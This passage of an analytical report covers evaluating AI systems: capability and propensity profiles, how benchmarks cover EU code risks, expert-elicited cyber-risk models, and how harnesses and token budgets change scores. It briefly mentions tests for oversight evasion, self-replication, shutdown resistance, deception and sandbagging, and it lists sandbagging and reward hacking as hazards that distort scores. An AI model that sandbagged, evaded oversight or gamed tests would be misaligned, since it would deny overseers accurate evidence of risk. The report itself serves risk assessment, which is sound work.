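These results are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. Predictions from the demand ratings are no better than those from the retrained language model on familiar tasks, but they are better on unfamiliar material. That matters more to an employer, whose applications do not come from a benchmark. The predicted probabilities are also close to the actual success rates, with an average gap of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on unseen benchmarks.

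Prediction accuracy fell most for the models that reason step by step. AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on unseen benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, the strongest model in the study. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because the 20 benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands and contain too few very hard questions. o1 answered 84% of all the questions correctly, which left few failures to learn from. A frontier model of late 2026 would presumably leave even fewer. The team proposes extending the scales to level 10 and adding harder questions. Without these changes, the method can't locate the limits of the most capable models.

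Microsoft's summary gives the accuracy of predictions on new tasks as about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This appears to be the preprint's AUROC for those two models on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 and 0.87. If so, the 88% is not the share of predictions that came true, and it describes the two most predictable models under the easiest conditions.

The figures in the table also show how well the trained program predicts, and someone who has only the 18-number profile will predict less well. A developer that wants others to anticipate its system's failures should therefore release the result for each question along with the demand ratings, so that they can train their own predictor.

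### From a gap in the profile to a listed limitation

The S-shaped curve has a simple formula:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − demand)))

When ability equals demand, the probability is 50%. The number a sets how steeply success falls as the demand rises.

Here is an invented example with a = 2. The employer wants its hiring assistant to reschedule three rounds of interviews at two sites whenever an interviewer drops out. The system has an ability of 4.2 in knowledge and 2.6 in planning. The task demands 3 in knowledge, because the assistant must know the rules on working hours and notice, and 4 in planning. (ADeLe has no planning scale, so this assumes that somebody has added one.)

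Averaging gives an ability of 3.4 against a demand of 3.5, for which the formula gives a 45% chance of success. An employer might accept that for a first draft that a recruiter will correct. Taken separately, knowledge gives 92% and planning gives 6%. If the task can't succeed without a workable plan, 6% is a much better estimate, because surplus knowledge doesn't help. The result also depends on the slope, a. With a = 1, planning alone would give 20%, so readers need the slope to interpret a profile.

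A system is also reliable only at levels below its ability score. This system has a knowledge score of 4.2, but it answers only half of the knowledge questions at that level correctly. To get 99% right, it would need questions at around level 1.9. An employer who took the score to mean that the system is reliable up to level 4 would be badly mistaken.

The planning gap can go straight into the list of limitations that a vendor keeps under Annex IV or an employer keeps under NIST's Map function. The entry might look like this:

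| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limitation | Usually fails at tasks that require long or changing plans |
| Evidence | Planning ability 2.6, slope 2; number of level 4 questions tested; model version and date |
| Affected task | Rescheduling several rounds of interviews (planning demand 4) |
| Expected success | About 6%, calculated from the curve and not yet observed |
| Possible harm | Applicants miss an interview or lose their place |
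| Response | A recruiter makes the schedule, and the assistant only drafts the invitations |
| Review | When the vendor changes the model or adds a scheduling tool |

The profile supplies the first two rows and, once somebody has rated the task, the expected success. People who know how the firm recruits supply the harm and the response. An equally wide gap in spatial reasoning might never appear on the list, because nothing the assistant does depends on it.

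For the frontier model, by contrast, a planning gap is reassuring if it prevents the model from running a network attack. But even a 6% success rate gives an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. General ability scores also can't replace hacking tests, since none of ADeLe's 18 scales measures skill at breaking into computers.

### Profiles for workplace tasks

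To judge which AI systems suit which kinds of work, Prunty and colleagues had to decide whether a strength can make up for a weakness, as was assumed in calculating the 45% figure. Their August 2026 study adapts ADeLe's rating method but uses a different set of abilities, taken from research on human cognition. These cover memory, control of attention and plans, understanding of objects and space, and social skills.

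The team again began with 18 capabilities. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated how much each of about 19,500 questions from 22 benchmarks demanded of each capability. Their ratings barely agreed on two capabilities, attention and remembering to do something later, so the team dropped both. Among the remaining 16, many demands rose and fell together from question to question, which made it impossible to tell which capability had caused a failure, so the team merged the 16 into eight dimensions.

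To combine the eight, they used a rule called a soft minimum. For each dimension that a question requires, take the margin m, which is ability minus demand. The combined score is

z = α − (1/τ) · log(average of exp(−τm))

and the probability of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The constant α is the same for all systems. The setting τ determines how much the weakest ability counts. Near zero, the rule is a plain average, and strengths fully offset weaknesses. As τ grows, only the worst margin matters. Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1. In the scheduling example, with the margins multiplied by the slope of 2 and α at zero, this gives about 11%, compared with 45% for the average and 6% for the weakest ability alone.

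Prunty and colleagues chose the setting by simulation. They created 20 artificial systems with known abilities, generated their answers and tested how well the method recovered the abilities. On the worst-recovered dimension, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.61 with plain averaging and 0.76 with τ = 1. But they used the same rule to generate the answers and to analyse them, so the test shows that the calculation works if the rule is right. They acknowledge that nobody has yet checked whether real tasks follow the rule.

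They then profiled six systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI.

| Dimension | Average level | Correct answers on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts and concepts) | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Episodic memory (particular events) | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57.3% |
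| Instrumental reasoning (what actions and objects can achieve) | 1.22 | 56.8% |
| Object permanence (keeping track of things out of view) | 0.29 | 45.8% |

All six systems had similar profiles, with strong results on facts, language and social understanding and weak results on planning and objects. The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out mainly in planning, where it scored 4.25 and the runner-up scored 2.37.

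The systems answered 59% of the questions that need semantic memory and 57% of those that need planning, yet their estimated levels on these dimensions are 5.59 and 1.99. Nearly every question needs both, so accuracy can't separate them, and the method has to infer the difference from how failures increase with each demand. A profile is meant to make this kind of distinction, but the result depends heavily on the statistical model. No question in the battery reaches level 5 on any dimension, so a level of 5.59 is an extrapolation. The three lowest estimates are also the hardest to separate from the others. Since the team does not assume that level 4 on one scale is as hard as level 4 on another, the ranking of dimensions is less certain than the comparison of systems within each one.

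To measure demand, the team surveyed employees and kept 410 responses from six fields of work, from warehousing to client care. Each person picked the five most important activities in their job and, for each one, designed a "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among the five capabilities it would need most. Planning, memory and language ranked near the top for almost every activity. The team then calculated a suitability score for each system by averaging its abilities, weighted by these points. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18 activities.

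The scores rank systems, but they do not predict how often any of them would succeed. Employees rated how important each ability is, not how much of it their work requires, so planning could get the same rating from someone who books one meeting room and someone who runs a port. They also described what a person needs to do the job, and software may do it differently. The team tested models on their own, mostly with written questions, while a firm would use them with tools and memory that can make up for some weaknesses. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot. Their averaging rule at this stage also lets a strength partly offset a weakness, which is reasonable for finding promising uses but less so for finding dangerous ones.

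### Measuring propensities

In these models, more capability never lowers the chance of success, but too much or too little of a propensity can. For example, a hiring assistant summarizes CVs badly if it is so ready to fill gaps that it invents jobs, or so cautious that it marks much of a candidate's career as unverifiable.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, February 2026) extended the approach to tendencies. Each question gets an ideal band with a lower and an upper limit, instead of a single demand level. The probability of success is close to 1 in the middle of the band, about one half at either limit, and near zero far outside. The formula multiplies one S-curve that rises at the lower limit by another that falls at the upper limit, then rescales the product so that its peak is 1. If too much of a tendency can never hurt, the upper limit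 disappears and the formula becomes the ordinary curve for capabilities.

One example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless system takes the 1% chance and an overly timid one takes the $10, so only a system between the two extremes chooses well. How far a system can lean either way and still choose well depends on the question. A slight preference for red can make a system choose $100 in a red pot over $101 in a blue one, but it would take a strong preference to make it choose the red pot if the blue one held $200.

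The assistant's tendency to fill gaps would be placed on a scale from −3 to +3. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good summary requires a value between −1 and +1. Under the paper's formula with a basic slope of 1, a system at 0 almost always succeeds, while a system at +2 or −2 succeeds about 7% of the time. An average error rate would not distinguish the last two, although the system at +2 makes damaging false claims about applicants and the one at −2 only wastes the recruiter's time.

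Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each, so that mistakes would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of skill. They instructed twelve models to lean one way or the other to various degrees. In most cases the measured propensity had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the instructed one, although some models' extraversion hardly changed. Without any instruction, the models differed considerably. Llama 3.2, for example, measured −2.79 on risk aversion, close to the reckless end of the scale.

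Adding propensities to ADeLe's capability ratings improved predictions slightly. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied, adding ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC by about 0.02. On six ordinary benchmarks, adding three propensities raised it by 0.019 for benchmarks left out of training and by almost nothing for those included in training. Propensities may not have a large effect on exam questions, and the team expects them to matter more when systems act over long periods or deal with people.

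The method defines the band as the range in which the system succeeds at the task, which is a problem for a risk assessor when success is itself the harm. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that a system with little tendency to manipulate people will be worse at persuading them. A developer assessing harmful manipulation would therefore want the system outside the band, and would have to set a separate limit for what is safe.

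### The OECD's indicators

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, introduced a simpler profile in 2025, the beta version of its AI Capability Indicators. More than 50 experts worked on the indicators over five years. The nine indicators cover language, creativity, problem solving, social skills, vision, handling objects, robotics, knowledge (with learning and memory), and metacognition, or thinking critically about one's own thinking. Each has five levels, and the highest describes full human equivalence. The OECD placed the AI systems of the time at level 2 or 3 on every indicator.

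These ratings are out of date. *From PISA to AI* said that they needed to reflect the systems of 2025, and that an update was planned for early 2026. Even so, *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) uses the scales to calculate the gap between the nine ratings and what each occupation requires. The gap is smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for work that involves contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding and responsibility. The hiring assistant does some of both, since summarising a CV is mostly information processing and deciding whom to reject is a judgement about a person.

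An employer can't use the OECD indicators to document a product, because they rate the state of AI in general and not any one system. The OECD's levels also describe what systems do "accurately and consistently", while an ADeLe ability marks the point at which a system fails half the time. The OECD's definition is more useful to an assessor, provided that somebody specifies what success rate counts as "consistently".

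The EU's rules for general-purpose models include no comparable scale. The code of practice lists 14 capabilities as possible sources of risk but gives no common way to score them, so two developers may describe the same capability in ways that nobody can compare.

### Are the dimensions real?

Critics can object that a profile presents a single capability as several, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reviews work by Ilić and Gignac, who compared 591 models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the figure at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. If one number captures nearly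 all the differences between models, the employer could use the average score instead of the profile.

But these results depend on which models and tests the researchers compare. Scores on all the tests will rise together in a sample that runs from tiny models to huge ones, much as children's reading and running both improve with age. The analysis that arrived at 90% also found almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming benchmark and a test of difficult general knowledge. *BenchScope* (2026) reports significant negative correlations in 40% of the pairs it examined, and attributes them to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern across a whole group reverses inside its subgroups. The general factor is least helpful for choosing among a few models of similar quality, which is the choice an employer usually faces.

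Zhou and colleagues avoid part of the problem because they calculate each model's abilities without reference to other models, but their demands are correlated across questions. They reply that most of these correlations are low or moderate, that only two exceed 0.8, and that even then a question can rate high on one scale and zero on the other. They attribute the correlations to the available benchmarks, which seldom test one ability at a time. This is a fair defence of treating the abilities as distinct concepts, but if a battery contains hardly any questions that need planning without logic, nobody can use it to estimate the two abilities separately. Prunty and colleagues accepted this when they merged 16 capabilities into eight. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of their scales predict success about as well as all 18, so the case for using all 18 rests more on explaining failures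 than on predicting them.

The complaint that researchers simply choose their dimensions is harder to answer. Statistical methods do not settle the number. *One Capability or Many?* reports that one team found three factors in its data and another found eight, and that the count depends partly on the rule for when to stop adding factors. Expert judgement doesn't settle the choice either. Zhou and colleagues left out working memory because they thought it revealed little about AI, but Prunty and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, included it.

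Zhou and colleagues call their list provisional and defend it on the grounds that people can apply the scales consistently and that the ratings predict success on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the alternatives they tried. This is decent evidence that the ratings as a set contain useful information, but weaker evidence for any single label, since a scale could predict well while measuring something other than its name suggests. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) calls for a more direct check, in which researchers predict which abilities should be related and which should not, then test whether the scores fit those predictions. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) addresses a related weakness, that ADeLe's levels rest on a rule of thumb, by tying the levels to the success rates of people who answered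 the same questions.

An assessor can do a smaller version of this check without waiting for the researchers. If the assistant's planning score in the profile is 2.6, the employer can give it 20 real scheduling problems, some simple and some hard, and see whether it fails where the curve predicts.

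## What benchmark scores leave out, and how a score becomes a risk estimate

A capability profile covers only abilities that somebody has tested. An employer can fill a gap in the hiring assistant's profile by writing tests based on its own work. The frontier model's developer has a harder job, because it must report on abilities such as evading human oversight, which some of the best-known benchmarks don't test.

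### What six well-known benchmarks cover

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared popular benchmarks with the EU code's list of capabilities and propensities. They read the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks these companies report, and chose five. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by experts, to see whether a newer test would do better.

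The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, has 115,700 of them, and BBQ, a test of social bias, has 58,492. Three others test common sense, difficult reasoning and resistance to popular misconceptions.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each question with the capabilities and propensities it tests. To check the labels, researchers labelled 597 of the questions themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two labellers always agree. It came to 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. These are some of the results:

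| Capability or propensity | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | about 105,000 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | about 56,000 | 17.2% |
| Unreliable performance | about 36,000 | 31.2% |
| Manipulation and deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Cyber offence | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 | 0.004% |
| Power-seeking | 15 | 0.1% |
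| Reasoning about itself | 11 | 0.2% |
| Autonomous operation | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automating AI research | 0 | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can have several labels. They give each benchmark equal weight, so reliability has a larger share than bias even though fewer questions concern it. Prandi and colleagues describe the shares as percentages of the relevant questions, but their counts match percentages of all the questions in each benchmark.

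The team then grouped the labels under the four risks that every signatory must assess. The code does not assign capabilities and propensities to particular risks, so the researchers did this themselves. By their count, 88.2% of the questions fall under harmful manipulation, 1.7% under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, 0.8% under cyber offence and 0.4% under loss of control. The first figure is misleading because nearly all of those questions are about hallucination or bias. Only about one question in 300 tests manipulation itself.

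### What the count can and cannot show

Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone cannot provide enough evidence for the risk assessment that the code requires. That is clearly right for these six benchmarks. They also write that there is no standardised way to detect self-replication or the evasion of oversight, but a count of questions in six benchmarks can't show that no such method exists.

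The team left out coding benchmarks because it saw little direct connection with safety, although programming is a large part of hacking. It also left out SecureBio's biosecurity tests, although its own survey says OpenAI and Anthropic use them. It acknowledges that companies commission confidential tests from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, but replies that these are not part of any public system of accountability. This is a good reason to exclude them from a study of public evidence, but it doesn't mean that nobody runs them.

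The zeros are also unsurprising because a multiple-choice question can't show whether a model can copy itself to another server. A tester has to give the model a computer and watch what it does. The UK AI Security Institute had already done something like this, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reproduces its 2025 results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o on tasks relevant to autonomous replication. Both models did well at obtaining computing power, but their results on the other tasks were more mixed.

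The labels for rare topics are less certain than the agreement figures suggest. The 597 questions that people checked probably included none of the 31 about hacking, so nobody knows how many hacking questions the model missed. Some labels also look wrong. The model marked 1,852 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, which an academic exam is unlikely to test. It marked the same number as testing hallucination, which suggests that it attached both labels to the same questions.

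### Tests available in 2026

By late 2026, researchers had published tests for several of the nearly empty rows. *SysAdmin* (2026) measures power-seeking. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) covers self-preservation, power-seeking, autonomous action, deception and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites studies of autonomous replication, resistance to shutdown, and systems that improve the software they act through.

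*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) sorts 1,188 items from 19 safety benchmarks under the code's four compulsory risks and gives results for 18 models. The pipeline runs the items in their original form, then with changes that preserve their intent, and then in scenarios where the model acts as an agent. Readers can view a model's average or worst result. The collection is less than a hundredth the size of the six benchmarks in *Bench-2-CoP*, but its designers chose the items for these risks. Question counts are also a poor measure of coverage, since one hacking task that takes a skilled team five hours may reveal more than a thousand exam questions.

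The remaining gap is how a system's capabilities and propensities work together. A developer could test each separately and still not know this. According to *SysAdmin*, loss of control requires both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a system would have to use several capabilities in sequence, over long periods and in real environments.

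### Construct validity

A benchmark can have thousands of questions on a topic and still have low construct validity, meaning it doesn't measure what it is supposed to. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, warns that when validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

A model that correctly answers every question on a benchmark about how dangerous viruses spread and cause disease has the knowledge of a good textbook. Someone who wanted to build a biological weapon would also need materials, equipment, laboratory skill, and the ability to work out why an experiment had failed. If lacking these is what usually stops people, the high score overstates the danger. A low score can also understate it, because a model might do badly on the benchmark and still be good at working out why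 an experiment failed, which the benchmark doesn't test.

The same benchmark can therefore be a valid test of knowledge but not of the ability to build a weapon. An evaluator who reports the score has to explain which of the two it is evidence of. Developers often skip this step. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* that OpenAI's o1 system card lists many biological test results without translating any of them into real-world risk.

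*Bench-2-CoP* contains examples of low validity. About 800 of its questions are labelled "misalignment", but most come from philosophy exams and test knowledge of ethical theories. A model can explain Kant and still ignore what its user wants. Most of the questions about hallucination are ordinary factual questions from MMLU, where a wrong answer may come from ignorance rather than a tendency to invent things. Most of the 9,502 questions labelled as testing images and sound contain only text, such as geometry problems that describe a diagram.

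The code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but gives developers a lot of freedom in how to achieve them. For the frontier model's hacking exercises, internal validity means that the model solved them by hacking and not, for example, by reading answers someone had left in a file. External validity means that the result carries over to a real company's network. A developer can establish internal validity by reading the transcripts, but external validity is much harder to establish, and experts disagree about it.

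### Risk tiers and the safety margin

A developer with good tests still has to decide which results are too dangerous. Under Measure 4.1 of the code published by the European Commission, signatories define risk tiers, which are levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. They may add propensities or risk estimates to the definition. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Signatories also estimate when one of their models will pass the highest tier reached so far. They must use tiers for the four compulsory risks, but may use different criteria for some other risks if tiers don't fit.

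A tier is usually a description rather than a score. In a template for safety frameworks by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the sample tier for cyber offence is a model that can carry out sophisticated attacks autonomously. Somebody then has to decide which test result would show that a model can do this, which raises the question of construct validity again.

The safety margin is the gap a developer leaves between the measured result and the limit. Suppose a developer sets a tier at 80 of 100 hacking exercises, and its new frontier model solves 70. Its earlier models typically solved 12 more exercises a few months after release, once users had given them better tools. The developer should then treat the new model as if it solves 82, and add the stronger safeguards now. With a margin of eight, it would treat the model as if it solves 78, and wouldn't add them yet. The code suggests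 considering how accurate similar assessments were in the past, but it requires only an "appropriate" margin and doesn't give a number.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) argues that tiers have another weakness, because a developer that measures only capability can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are sufficient. Experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) favoured tiers that link capabilities to quantified expected harm, with systematic qualitative analysis where quantification fails.

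### Multiplying attempts, success and harm

The basic formula is simple:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

An attacker has to complete every step, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If an attack has ten steps and the attacker has a 90% chance at each, it succeeds only 35% of the time. Help therefore makes little difference at a step that is already easy, but it can multiply the risk at the hardest one.

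In a hypothetical example, a developer's previous model solved 50 of 100 hacking exercises and its new one solves 70. Experts estimate how this improvement would affect two kinds of crime: ransomware attacks on small firms with outdated software, and theft from banks' payment systems.

| | Small firms, old model | Small firms, new model | Banks, old model | Banks, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
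| Attackers | 100 | 300 | 10 | 10 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of breaking in | 5% | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Chance of getting the money afterwards | 50% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Harm per success | €40,000 | €40,000 | €5 million | €5 million |
| Expected harm per year | €2 million | €24 million | €8 million | €9 million |

The same 20-point rise multiplies the expected harm to small firms by 12 and raises the expected harm to banks by an eighth. Breaking in was the hard part of attacking the small firms, so when the model makes it easier, novices start attacking them too. The gangs that rob banks could already break in with stolen passwords. Bank staff stop them by checking large payments by phone, and the model doesn't help the gangs get past those checks.

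This difference depends on the victims, so no benchmark could have predicted it. Someone still has to supply the figures in the table and convert "70 exercises" into "20%".

### SaferAI's pilot

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to obtain such figures by asking experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes its approach, states that a formula that converts capability directly into risk would be preferable. There are no data to derive one from, so SaferAI borrowed a practice from the nuclear industry in which experts make individual estimates, discuss them and estimate again. The researchers then combine the second set of estimates.

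The pilot by Murray and colleagues, published in March 2025, looked at one step in an attack on a large US company, the creation and installation of malware after a successful phishing email. Professional forecasters had estimated that a criminal group without AI would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step. The researchers picked five of the 40 exercises in Cybench, a hacking benchmark. The fastest human team had taken seven minutes to solve the easiest of these and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each exercise, experts estimated the group's chance of success if that exercise were the hardest its language model could solve.

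The experts had 15 minutes per exercise to read, estimate, discuss and revise. Of the 20 people invited, seven took part to the end, and the researchers excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question.

For the easiest exercise, the remaining experts' final answers ranged from 25.5% to 28%, so they thought a model at this level would hardly help. For the hardest, the answers were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. Their average, 58%, is far from all five. If the rest of the formula stays the same, the expert who answered 75% would expect about twice as much harm as those who answered 38%.

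The split matches the experts' two discussion groups. The group with the high estimates argued that many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from a model that solves such hard problems. The other group thought that the exercises are neat, isolated puzzles, while real malware involves many connected problems at once, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Both groups had the same information about what the model could do, but they disagreed about the construct validity of the exercises.

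The discussions also moved the experts' estimates closer together. On the fourth exercise, one expert moved from 40% to 55% after seeing colleagues' estimates of 55% and 60%. The five answers are therefore closer to two independent opinions than to five. Murray and colleagues conclude that more exercises of this kind won't help. They recommend trials that measure uplift directly, combinations of tests with different weaknesses, and research into why experts disagree about a test.

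### Nine models of cyberattacks

In SaferAI's larger study, published in December 2025, Murray and colleagues estimated all four factors for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They first estimated the risk without AI, using police data, industry reports and case studies, and had one expert review each risk model. They divided the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods.

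They then considered 24 benchmarks that might indicate how much AI helps. They rejected most, often because the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions or had a language model grade the answers. They kept Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, which matters a great deal in phishing, but the study uses them as a proxy for that ability because the researchers found no suitable benchmark.

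Nine of the 43 security experts the team approached estimated values for a model of ransomware attacks on small firms. The model of this attack had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so a full set was 50 estimates, each with a range. The process takes weeks or months. For the other eight kinds of attack, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered in the roles of five imaginary experts, and a human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

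To combine the estimates, a computer draws a random value for each factor from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times with different experts. The result is a spread of possible annual losses. For seven of the nine attacks, the expected loss was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across all nine, so a developer that looked only at the chance of success would miss much of it.

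In the other two cases, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated risk fell. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's assumption that AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers, and partly to Claude giving narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the average. The narrower ranges are a flaw in the method, so the decrease they caused is not evidence that AI lowers the actual risk.

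In the ransomware model for small firms, Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the team multiplied everything together, the human estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times as high as Claude's. Moderate disagreements can produce a gap this large because they compound when multiplied. If one panel's estimate is 1.8 times the other's on each of the four factors, its total is more than ten times as high.

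The human experts' estimates also had problems. One expert estimated a value with AI at a third of the value without it, apparently because they overlooked the value without AI. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's did not reliably give wider ranges, so the ranges are an imperfect guide to how unsure one should be.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. This seems right, because if a developer's limit were €10 million a year and two panels arrived at €3 million and €30 million, the choice of panel would determine whether the release went ahead. The models are more useful for comparing risks and for finding the assumption behind a disagreement. In the pilot, that assumption was whether hacking exercises resemble real attacks, which researchers can investigate.

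### Attackers, safeguards and exposure

A risk estimate requires the number of attackers, their skill and their motives, as well as a benchmark score. This information is hard to get because criminals don't publish it and firms often keep quiet about attacks to protect their reputations. Failed attacks, which must be counted to calculate a success rate, are especially hard to count.

Safeguards can change the risk estimate as much as the model's ability does. SaferAI's study assumes attackers have full access to the model's dangerous capabilities, because determined people could usually get around the safeguards of the time. The study suggests adding the probability of access as another factor. In the example of the small firms, suppose the developer's filters stop nine in ten attackers from using the new model, and newcomers who can't use it give up. The expected harm is then €4.2 million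 a year instead of €24 million. If somebody publishes a way around the filters, the expected harm returns to €24 million, though the benchmark score is still 70.

Exposure means how many potential victims there are and how well they defend themselves. If the small firms updated their software and the chance of breaking in fell from 20% to 5%, the harm would fall to €6 million, even with three times as many attackers. The study leaves out such responses on the grounds that attackers usually adopt AI faster than defenders. Its estimates may therefore be too high where defenders react quickly.

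The formula also doesn't work for an attack that has never happened, because the number of past attempts is zero, and zero multiplied by any uplift is still zero. An assessor therefore can't use the simple version for loss of control or entirely new kinds of attack, and has to build scenarios and estimate the absolute numbers from scratch.

An average can also obscure the risk of a rare disaster. A guaranteed loss of €1 million a year and a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of losing €1 billion have the same expected value, but few people would treat them alike. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) allows for something similar, as one of its sample formats pairs a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros.

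An outside tester with access to the model can supply the score, and perhaps better evidence of uplift than the developer has. Police, insurers and security companies know more about attackers and victims than either the tester or the developer. The tester still depends on the developer for usage figures and the failure rate of the filters.

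## How test conditions change a result, and what a report must state

An outside tester can score the frontier model, but the score depends on how the tester ran the exercises. Suppose the model solved 70 of 100 exercises with a code editor, a file for its notes and five attempts at each. With one attempt and no notes, it might solve only 45. Both scores can be correct, because each describes the model together with its harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which it carries out a task) and its budget (the computing, time or money it may use).

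Models now work through tasks in many steps, and a harness that doesn't preserve information from earlier steps can make a capable model fail. Harnesses mattered less when testers asked a chatbot a question and graded the answer. OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), reports that GPT-5.5 did better in the company's own hacking tests when the harness used compaction. Compaction keeps the information a task needs as the record of earlier steps grows.

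The company that hosts a model can also affect the result, for instance by running a compressed version or limiting how much text the model can take in. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for third-party evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), advises testers to compare a few early results with published scores and investigate any large difference.

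### Budgets and lower bounds

Evaluators often measure budgets in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. If the 59% is a relative gain, as the wording suggests, a model that completed 10 steps of an attack with the smaller budget would complete up to about 16 with the larger one.

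If a model's score is still rising when the test reaches its token limit, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. An attempt that succeeds after 8 million tokens also counts as a success under a limit of 10 million or 100 million, so raising the limit can only add successes. If the score levels off well before the limit, it is probably close to the best the model can do with that harness.

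AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. At that rate of about five points per doubling, the next five points would take another 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million.

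These budgets are within an attacker's reach. An attempt limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 an attempt, a model that succeeds 5% of the time costs $200 per success, so a score that low can still be worrying.

A low token limit affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a cyber range that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded zero for every model. The limit also affects a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, the time horizon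 at 80% reliability was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Estimated progress over the past year was also about 60% faster at the higher limit.

More computing does not improve results on every task. On a benchmark of health questions, the scores of every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual computing budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running its code. Summarising a CV may be more like answering the health questions, since the hiring assistant gets no signal that it has made a mistake.

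### Five hazards that distort a score

Even with a good harness and a large budget, a score can be too high or too low. OpenAI's guidance covers five hazards: refusals, contamination, broken tasks, reward hacking and sandbagging.

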